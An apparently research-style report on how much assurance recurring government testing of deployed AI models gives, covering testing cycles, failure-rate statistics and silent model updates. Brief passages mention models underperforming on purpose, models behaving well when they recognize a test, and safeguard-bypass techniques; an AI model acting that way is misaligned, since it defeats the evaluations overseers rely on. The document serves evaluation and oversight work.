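# Recurring government testing of deployed AI models: how much assurance it can give

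## What recurring government testing is and what it is compared with

Governments began testing advanced AI models in late 2023, and most of what they have published concerns models that were new or unreleased when tested. Under recurring government testing, a public body, or a private one acting for it, would evaluate a model repeatedly for as long as people use it. Proposals in several countries would require this by law. Supporters often compare it to software security, where companies routinely pay outsiders to attack their systems and then fix the flaws those outsiders find.

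The case for repeating tests is that their results can go out of date. A model might pass its tests when its maker releases it in January. That result remains a true record of what testers did to one version of the model, with the methods they had at the time. But by July the company may have updated the model or connected it to new tools, users may have used it for tasks nobody tested, and outsiders may have published new ways around its safeguards. Some of the January findings will still hold, but nobody can tell which ones without testing again.

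### Terms

Assurance means justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, based on evidence that someone other than its maker has checked. The claim needs to be specific enough to test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the program was fair because a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could use the same data because nobody had settled beforehand which claim a test of fairness should check. The claim "this model is safe" also doesn't specify what a test should check.

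A deployed model is a model in use by the public, by customers or inside the company that made it. Users usually interact with it as part of a deployed system, which also includes the model's instructions, the tools it can operate, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring. Loosening a filter changes the system without changing the model, so testers have to specify which of the two a result describes.

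In an evaluation, testers measure a model or system by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Red-teaming is an open-ended search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. Its closest equivalent in ordinary computer security is the penetration test, in which authorised experts try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. An audit is broader than an evaluation or red-teaming, because the auditor checks a company's claims, systems and practices against a standard, and testing the model is one part of that. One proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they support.

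### What a test can be evidence for

Many government tests check whether a model can do something specific, such as break into a computer network unaided. A success shows that it can, but a model that fails might still succeed for someone with better prompts, better tools or more computing power. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out anything close to the most that a well-motivated user could get from a model.

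Another claim is that the safeguards hold: the model's trained refusals and the filters around it stop people from misusing its abilities. One successful attack disproves this, but failed attacks, however many, show only that those particular attacks don't work. The claim can also become outdated even if the company changes nothing. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems, so a test that found those defences sound a month earlier could not have included it.

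Tests can also check whether a model cheats on a task or goes beyond its instructions without being asked to. Testers have to build situations that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. How reliable the results are depends on how closely those situations resemble real use and whether the model can tell it is being evaluated.

One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false. For example, a model might have a dangerous ability and refuse every request to use it, but still use it unasked while working on a harmless task. If a report gives only the result "passed", readers can't tell which of these claims the testers examined.

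### One testing cycle, step by step

Most government tests have been prompted by a company's plan to release a model. The AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) recorded that companies at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed that governments should test their models before release. The *Early lessons* document proposes further triggers across a model's life. One is a model overtaking the previous best on general benchmarks. Another is a significant change to the system, such as a link to web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or a service that lets customers train the model further. The third is a development outside the company, such as a newly discovered way around safeguards.

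Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer would. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Grey-box access is somewhere in between. The AI Security Institute asked for much more than a customer gets: a "helpful only" version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular conversations with the company's own evaluators. The practical reason is that a tester who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether the model could have done the task.

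Testers should choose tests based on a risk model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to a particular harm. The cheapest tests are automated question sets, where a second AI model grades the answers using instructions written by experts. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a longer task, often finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer. Expert red-teaming covers less but in more depth, and testers usually try each scenario only once. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have, say, a search engine, and they take the most care to design.

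AISI arranged such tests in three tiers, which it described as an ideal it was still working towards:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Adds manual work, new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks |

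A worrying result in one tier triggers testing in the next. The weak point is a false negative in the light tier, because a dangerous model that looks harmless there never reaches the experts. AISI listed how far lower tiers can replace higher ones as an unsolved question.

Before the runs begin, AISI's staff write down their methods and baselines, draft the report, and have reviewers approve all three. This preregistration keeps a rushed team from choosing its main finding after seeing the scores. During the runs, the testers try different prompts, settings and supporting software to get the model's best performance. They tune these on one set of tasks and measure on another, because tuning and measuring on the same tasks would overstate what the model can do.

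Testers send their report to the company, ideally in time to affect the release, and the public gets less information. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, said that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish selected results. A company's customers may therefore learn that testers found something without learning exactly which attack worked, even if the company knows.

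The company is responsible for repairs, which are difficult with AI models. A programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and rewrite them, but a model's unwanted behavior can't be located this way. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that fixes to a model already in use have to come quickly, which rules out retraining it from scratch. The company can instead add a filter, change an instruction or do a little extra training, but any of these may block the reported attack while leaving similar attacks working.

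The rest of the cycle therefore depends on the retest. A tester would have to repeat the attack that succeeded, try variations on it, and check that the repair had not broken something else. In its 2024 document, AISI calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities and safeguards over time, but describes no set procedure for confirming that a company has fixed what the testers found.

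### When to test, and who does it

Scheduled testing happens at fixed intervals, such as every six months, whether or not anything seems to have changed. It catches changes that nobody noticed or reported and limits how old the latest result can be, and it also gives a company a date to prepare for. Event-triggered testing happens when the risk has probably changed, but somebody has to notice the event and tell the tester. A company knows when it has updated its own model, but nobody in particular is responsible for noticing when an outsider publishes a new attack. Continuous testing, in which automated checks run all the time or software monitors live use, removes the gaps between scheduled tests but detects only what someone has thought to program it to look for.

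The resources needed for in-depth testing push any recurring scheme towards more automated tests. Giving ten models a full elevated-tier test every quarter would require forty tests a year, each lasting several weeks. A government would be tempted to repeat the light tier instead, but AISI warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

A government can test models with its own staff or license private organizations to do it, much as some countries let private garages inspect cars under public rules. Government staff can draw on secret information about hostile groups, which matters for judging whether a model would help them. Licensed organizations could add people and capacity faster, but the government would also have to check that they are competent. Access also tends to depend on the tester's status. In the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues, regulators have grey-box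 or white-box access, trusted private auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers have only black-box access.

### The testing bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation, not a regulator, inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, tests leading models before and after launch, and publishes many of its tools.

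Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing mainly on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

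The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the office to evaluate models or appoint experts to do so. The EU also belongs to an international network of testing institutes. The AI Security Institute (2026) reported in July that the network had just completed its first guidance on best practice.

METR, an American non-profit research group, is the best known of the private evaluators. It measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can finish on their own, and it reviews companies' safety claims. It also tracks companies' published safety policies, and the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted twelve companies that had them.

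The AI Security Institute has published evaluations of models that were new or awaiting release, including OpenAI's o1, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. NIST has likewise assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 soon after their release. Neither institute's publication list includes a scheduled second examination of a model that had been in use for half a year.

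Governments' unpublished testing may differ from what they publish. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute mentioned that it also regularly evaluated publicly available models, and some of its studies since then have examined deployed models. The public record may now be a poor guide to American testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstates the change, because NIST's list includes new guidance under the centre's new name. Even so, governments have published very little about how well repeated testing of the same deployed model works.

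### What CAISI found missing

The American centre has examined what happens after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and collected the views of practitioners at three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew 33, 26 and 157 people. They start from the limits of testing before release. A controlled environment cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and a model may give different answers to the same input.

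The participants found many of the basics missing. They had no agreed standards to monitor against. They asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted thresholds for how far a system may drift before somebody must act. Without those, a July measurement can't be interpreted. Correct answers to compare live outputs with were often late, expensive or unavailable. Developers could not always see how people were using their models, because the companies that had built products on those models held that information. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring found an anomaly.

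One participant observed that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events." Others asked how to build something lasting, how often to re-evaluate, whether to do so on set dates or in response to events, who has to fix the problems a test finds, and how monitoring differs from an audit. Anyone drafting a law on recurring testing would have to answer all of these questions.

Rao and colleagues worked from notes, kept the speakers anonymous and did not establish how many participants shared each complaint, so their paper cannot show how common a given gap is. Their literature search stopped in June 2025, and their subject is much wider than testing, running from server reliability to effects on society. The paper does show that CAISI, the US government's own testing centre, was still reporting the timing of re-evaluation as an open question in March 2026. When the White House announced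 plans in May 2026 to test advanced models before release, the research institute Data & Society criticised them in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, citing CAISI's findings and objecting to relying on a single check in a laboratory.

### A fair comparison with security testing

Penetration testing is a sensible comparison for recurring government testing, provided its effect isn't exaggerated. The tester and the client agree in advance on which systems are in scope, which methods are allowed and how long the work will last. The tester then attacks the systems and reports the weaknesses by severity. The client fixes the serious ones, and the tester checks the fixes. A competent tester does not certify that the system is secure, and everyone involved knows that flaws remain. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires a penetration test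 at least once a year and after any significant change.

A penetration test leaves the client with fewer flaws than before, and it follows known rules and has a track record that researchers can measure. AI testing should be held to the same standard. Requiring it to prove that a model is safe would demand more than security testing has ever delivered. AISI did not promise such proof, because in 2024 it judged the science too young for its evaluations to act as certification. But if nobody knows what share of a model's flaws the testers find, calling the exercise "penetration testing for AI" implies a measured track record that it does not have.

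### What "comparable assurance" would have to mean

Suppose a deployed system has 100 serious flaws, and the tests reach the parts of it that contain 60 of them. The testers find 30 of those 60, and the company repairs 24, so 76 flaws remain. The testing is useful, but it falls far short of certifying that the system is safe. Without knowing how many flaws the tests reached and what share of those the testers found, a reader of the report can't tell whether its 30 findings are nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction of them.

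So comparable assurance would require knowing which of the relevant abilities, safeguards, situations and versions the testers examined, and what share of flaws they detect. One way to measure that detection rate is to plant flaws and count how many the testers find without being told where they are. The AI Security Institute did something similar when it used an "auditing game" to compare ten methods for catching models that deliberately underperform. A rate measured this way applies to flaws like the planted ones, and applying it to other kinds requires further argument.

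The result would also need a known validity period. If an update adds 20 flaws to the 76 in the example, the system has 96, almost as many as it started with. A new attack can have the same effect without any update, by exploiting weaknesses that nobody could use before. The interval between tests therefore has to be based on measurements of how fast deployed systems and attacks change, not on a figure such as six months that only sounds reasonable. The result also has to expire early if the company adds a tool or someone publishes a new method of attack.

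Someone also has to repair the flaws that the tests find, with a deadline for the repairs and a retest to confirm them. Otherwise, testers could find the same 30 flaws in July that they found in January.

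## What a clean test result proves: the statistics

Testers sometimes try thousands of times to make a model fail without succeeding. Such a clean result puts an upper limit on how often the model fails, but that limit is looser than it seems and holds only under conditions that tests of AI models often don't meet.

### The limit after a run with no failures

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and testers run n independent trials on a random sample of those uses. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

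p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30. Some surgeons were claiming no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death might still have a true death rate of 3%.

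For 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, a 0.1% failure rate means 100,000 failures a day.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But a clean run does little to show whether failures would be few or many. If the model failed once in every 10,000 uses, 3,000 trials would still come out clean 74% of the time, and the public would encounter 10,000 failures a day.

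Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study that found no misgrading by one model in 2,800 runs, so the true rate could still be about 0.11%. They also cite a result of 0.0% in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, commenting that "zero is not a rate". Readers need the number of samples to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from such a figure. The rate also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volume in the same way, but uses three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any failure to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish.

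The limit can also be higher if the trials are not independent. If testers run 30 prompts 100 times each, they have 3,000 trials, but the share of prompts that cause trouble could still be as high as 9.5% because they tried only 30. The grader, often another AI model, may also miss failures. If it catches only half of them, the limit for 3,000 clean trials doubles to 0.2%.

### When the tests differ from real use

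The formula also requires the test inputs to be a random sample of real inputs. Suppose the tests represent only 70% of what people do with the model. Then 3,000 clean trials put an upper bound on the failure rate within that 70% and give no information about the rest. The model could fail on every remaining use, for an overall failure rate of 30%, and still pass all 3,000 trials.

Small differences in wording can affect how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not meant to trick the models being tested. They then estimated how likely several small models were to give a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a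 million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Testers who used only the original wording would almost certainly have recorded a clean result.

The formula holds only if rare inputs stay rare, and an adversary can make them common. Suppose that one input in a billion gets a dangerous answer out of the model. Random trials will almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users will hardly ever hit it. But someone who finds that input can use it every time and tell other people about it. A safeguard's strength therefore depends on how much effort it takes to find such an input, which random sampling doesn't measure. Red-teamers do search for these inputs, but their attempts aren't a random sample of the attacks that other people will try, so it would be a mistake to apply the 3/n rule to 3,000 failed attacks. Accidental changes in inputs can also make rare failures much more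 common, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

Philosophers call a result projectible if the evidence justifies extending it to new cases. Nelson Goodman used emeralds to show why this is hard to judge. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each is also "grue", his invented word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies this problem to AI testing. "The model refuses dangerous requests" and "the model refuses dangerous requests that look like the ones in the test" may both fit the same 3,000 clean trials. More trials of the same type won't show which is true, so testers have to vary the feature that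 might change the model's response.

Reynolds says a result carries over from one setting to another only if five things match, or separate evidence covers any that don't: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. The same check applies to combining two results. In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the materials, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a research tool. Both findings could be sound even if a fifth of the finished memos left out a controlling case, because neither study measured omissions. Similarly, vendors of real legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases, but researchers later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

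A government could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its testers find that a model rarely misbehaves, and the company finds that its monitoring software catches 99% of the misbehavior that staff have planted. Multiplying the rate of misbehavior by the 1% that the software misses would give a very low rate of undetected misbehavior, but the 99% may not hold for misbehavior that nobody planted.

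### The limit on proving very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

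They asked what an observer could conclude from watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the program, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This equals one half when t equals t₀, so after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. To get even odds of a billion clean hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but then the conclusion rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million clean hours after testing for only 1,000 must more or less believe before the test that the program will run that long without failing.

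Butler and Finelli of NASA came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait to see a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

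Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect. A flight computer has to process inputs at the speed of a real flight, but testers can put questions to thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for systems that get few inputs in use and that testers can run much faster than real time. Testers could reasonably collect 300,000 clean answers to short questions, enough to support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000. But language models also get far more use than flight computers. Angell and colleagues note that people query them billions of times a day, and ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion clean trials. Somebody also has to grade the answers, and Butler and Finelli found that grading often takes longer than running the program. When the model works as an agent on tasks that take hours, each trial is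 slow, so the testing problem is much closer to the one for aircraft.

Finding and fixing flaws helps less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The gains shrink because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply add the failure-free hours from before a repair to those after it.

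### What repeated rounds add

Recurring testing gives testers several chances to find a flaw. A simple formula shows how much the extra chances are worth. Suppose each round finds a given flaw with probability p, provided the tests are capable of finding it at all. A share b of flaws lies outside anything the tests can see, perhaps because nobody has thought to look for that kind of failure or because the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. The share of flaws that m independent rounds will find is then

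(1 − b)(1 − (1 − p)^m).

The first factor is the share of flaws the tests can detect, and the second is the chance that at least one of the m rounds finds such a flaw. The table uses p = 0.3 and b = 0.4, which are illustrative, not measured. The last column gives the chance that the model has a serious flaw if every round finds none, assuming a 20% chance before testing.

| Independent rounds | Share of flaws found | Remaining chance of a serious flaw if all rounds are clean |
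|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 18% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 46% | 12% |
| 8 | 56.5% | 10% |
| No limit | 60% | 9% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For example, if 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, one round of testing exposes 36 of them. That leaves 964 models with clean results, of which 164, or 17%, are flawed. Eight rounds expose about 113 of the 200, leaving about 887 models with clean results, of which about 87, or 10%, are flawed.

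Eight clean rounds halve the original 20% chance of a flaw, but no number of rounds can bring it below 9%, because there are some flaws the tests can't detect. If the tests could detect every flaw, eight clean rounds would bring the chance down to 1.4%. Widening the tests can therefore help more than repeating them. If b, the share of flaws the tests can't detect, is 0.2 instead of 0.4, four rounds find 61% of flaws, slightly more than the 60% that unlimited rounds could find with b at 0.4.

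The answer also depends on the 20% at the start, which is a judgment. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that avoiding such a judgment by using the cautious 3/n limit as the failure rate can backfire when the limit is fed into a later decision, because this treats the worst case as the expected one. The paper advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", which means stating the prior belief and the reasons for it openly so that others can dispute it.

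The formula overestimates how many flaws testing finds because it assumes all visible flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half the visible flaws are easy, with a 50% chance of being found in each round, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but eight rounds now find only 47% of all flaws, because most of the visible flaws left for the later rounds are hard ones.

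At the other extreme from independent rounds, testers could put the same questions to an unchanged model every time and get the same answers. The share of flaws found would then stay at 18% and the remaining risk at 17%, whether there were two rounds or eighty. Most real programs would fall between these extremes. Hiring a different team helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar approach in software engineering, where separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that their mistakes won't coincide. In experiments, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Likewise, a flaw that the first team of testers missed is more likely to be hard to find, so the second team is more likely to miss it too.

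Because models generate text partly at random, asking the same question again may produce a different answer. Angell and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests. When they sampled one answer per request, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Testers who repeat questions on that scale can find failures they would miss with a single answer, but only on the questions they chose.

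### Estimating the flaws nobody found

If two teams test the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws and team B finds 15, and 6 flaws appear on both lists. Team B found 6 of team A's 20 flaws, or 30%. If team B found 30% of all flaws, its 15 findings are 30% of the total, so the total is 50. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 have not been found.

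This works only if the set of flaws stays the same while both teams work, so the company can't update the model partway through. The teams must not share leads, and they need a way to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, which is hard when a model's failures can't be traced to particular lines of code. The flaws also have to be about equally easy to find. If some are obvious, both teams will find those, and the large overlap will make the estimated total too low. With 12 shared findings instead of 6, the estimate would be 25 flaws in all, with only 2 unseen. The overlap might be that large because the teams found nearly everything or because they used the same tools.

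Software engineers have used the method since 1992 on inspections, in which people read code or documents looking for faults, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Their experience suggests that its estimates tend to be too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) found that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software development doesn't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. So two teams of AI testers should read an estimate of 21 unseen flaws as "probably at least 21". That estimate covers only the flaws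 that their methods could have found, so the blind share must be added to it.

A count of flaws also doesn't show how many people will run into them. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates that from user reports. If 40 of 1,000 reports describe a flaw that nobody else reported, the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is about 40/1,000, or 4%. The estimate, which the paper calls an upper bound, is one only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common flaws and 25 reports, it was too low in nearly half of the samples. The reports also have to come from real users. If they come from red-teamers, the 4% is the chance that the next red-team finding will be new, which may help in deciding when to stop testing but doesn't measure the risk to the public.

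### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

A tester can learn more from each trial than whether the model passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even when none had appeared. They took the ten riskiest questions from a sample of 100 to 1,000. Then they used extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, to forecast how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be.

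They checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 questions, many of them about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their wider tests of the single worst question, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

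The test questions and the later ones came from the same pool, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. The forecasts also extended to at most 1,000 times the sample size, while one day of 100 million uses is 100,000 times the size of a 1,000-question test.

In 2026 several groups published ways to measure the rate of one particular failure with less computation. Angell and colleagues change the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They count those answers, then correct the count for how much less likely the original model was to produce each one. This matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to half-finished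 answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

Reichherzer and colleagues start from two versions of a model, one before and one after some safety training. They move the model back past the earlier version until failures become common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate to the trained version. In tests on short pieces of code written by a small open model, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Each batch of estimates took about 1,000 graded samples, plus an ungraded scan that used fewer resources, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of samples. The worst estimate was about eight times too low, and another was five times too high. On one of the same tasks, a correction method like that of Angell and colleagues gave an answer about 60 times too low, because the altered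 model rarely produced the kind of failure that the real one did.

These newer methods require access to the inside of a model, or at least to its full word probabilities, so a black-box tester can't use them. They also require a failure that someone has already defined and a grader can recognize. They improve on "no failures in 3,000 trials" by estimating a failure rate, but they don't reduce the share of flaws that the tests can't detect.

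OpenAI has instead worked on the problem of unrealistic inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that replays past conversations between users and an older model, has a new model write the next reply, and counts the undesired replies. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of undesired behavior. When the rate of a behavior changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Old conversations can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet, but they are much closer to ordinary use than questions written for a test. Outside testers usually can't get such data, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the conversations are private. To use this method, a government would need either access to the company's records or a way to check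 the results of a simulation run by the company.

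## How deployed models change between tests

When a software company discloses a security flaw, it lists the affected versions, and customers can check whether they use one. An AI model's name doesn't identify a specific version. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that the name only directs a request to a service, and that the company can change almost any part of that service while keeping the name.

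### What can change under the same name

A company can change a model's weights by training it further or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save computing power. It can also rewrite the system instructions, the text it adds to a conversation before the user's first message. It can change the routing, which determines which model answers a request. Facchini (2026) found an example in Google's changelog for *Auditing a Moving Target*. Since October 8, 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company can also change a filter without changing the model, as Anthropic did on July 1, 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights.

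New tools can give a model abilities it lacked during the test, and the documents it retrieves may change every day even if the company changes nothing. Companies also try out changes on some users first, so testers and the public may be using different systems on the same day.

Changing a deployed model's settings can also change its behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Companies sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass a test and then misbehave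 after this setting changes. Kaplan deliberately trained the model on harmful advice, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

Even a supposedly fixed model version can change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a version of Claude whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it doesn't update, and found that one component of the model's bias had halved while a related one stayed the same. A single overall score could have hidden the change. Kaplan also found that harmful training shifted some traits but left an overall score unchanged.

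A test result can also go out of date when the company has changed nothing and so has nothing to announce. Vadlamani and colleagues note that users may change their behavior in response to a model's answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that improvements in supporting software can make safeguards inadequate even if the model's abilities stay the same.

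### What companies disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examined whether outsiders can find out about the changes companies make to their models. It covered nine companies that offer their own models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. Abraham and Bucknall asked 29 questions, such as whether customers can choose a version that won't change, whether the changelog covers changes in behavior, and whether the company repeats its safety tests after an update. One person scored the answers from public documents and ordinary API access, and a second checked the evidence.

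The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8, although Meta's API was partly closed to new users during the study. Companies did much better at publishing safety results than at showing which system the results describe:

| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
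| A changelog | 8 |
| Measured safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a version that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name stands for | 2 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the tested version is the one in service | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't specify which dated version produced each result. Only Anthropic names the version it tested, but some scores in its Claude Opus 4.7 report are the highest across several internal versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which version the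 chatbot uses, so testers can't assume that API results apply to it.

Abraham and Bucknall also used four criteria to score seven services that host other companies' models. Six met three of the criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. The host can affect a test's result. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents. A tester can record the hash and check later whether the deployment has changed, so it is technically possible to fill in the missing last row of the table.

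Terms of service limit who can look for changes. By the study's count, six of the nine companies restrict outside testing. Only Cohere explicitly forbids benchmarking, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses about competing products that a company could interpret as covering it. Counting these clauses as restrictions is a strict reading, since academic testers aren't usually building rival products. Still, Anthropic enforced one in July 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's API access, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. A government body would normally negotiate its own access, so these terms mainly hinder independent researchers who might notice a change between official tests.

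The scores measure public disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence that a company secretly swaps its models. A government could require companies to show it unpublished records. Without them, its testers would have as much trouble as everyone else matching an old result to the current system.

### How far an audit result can move in a year

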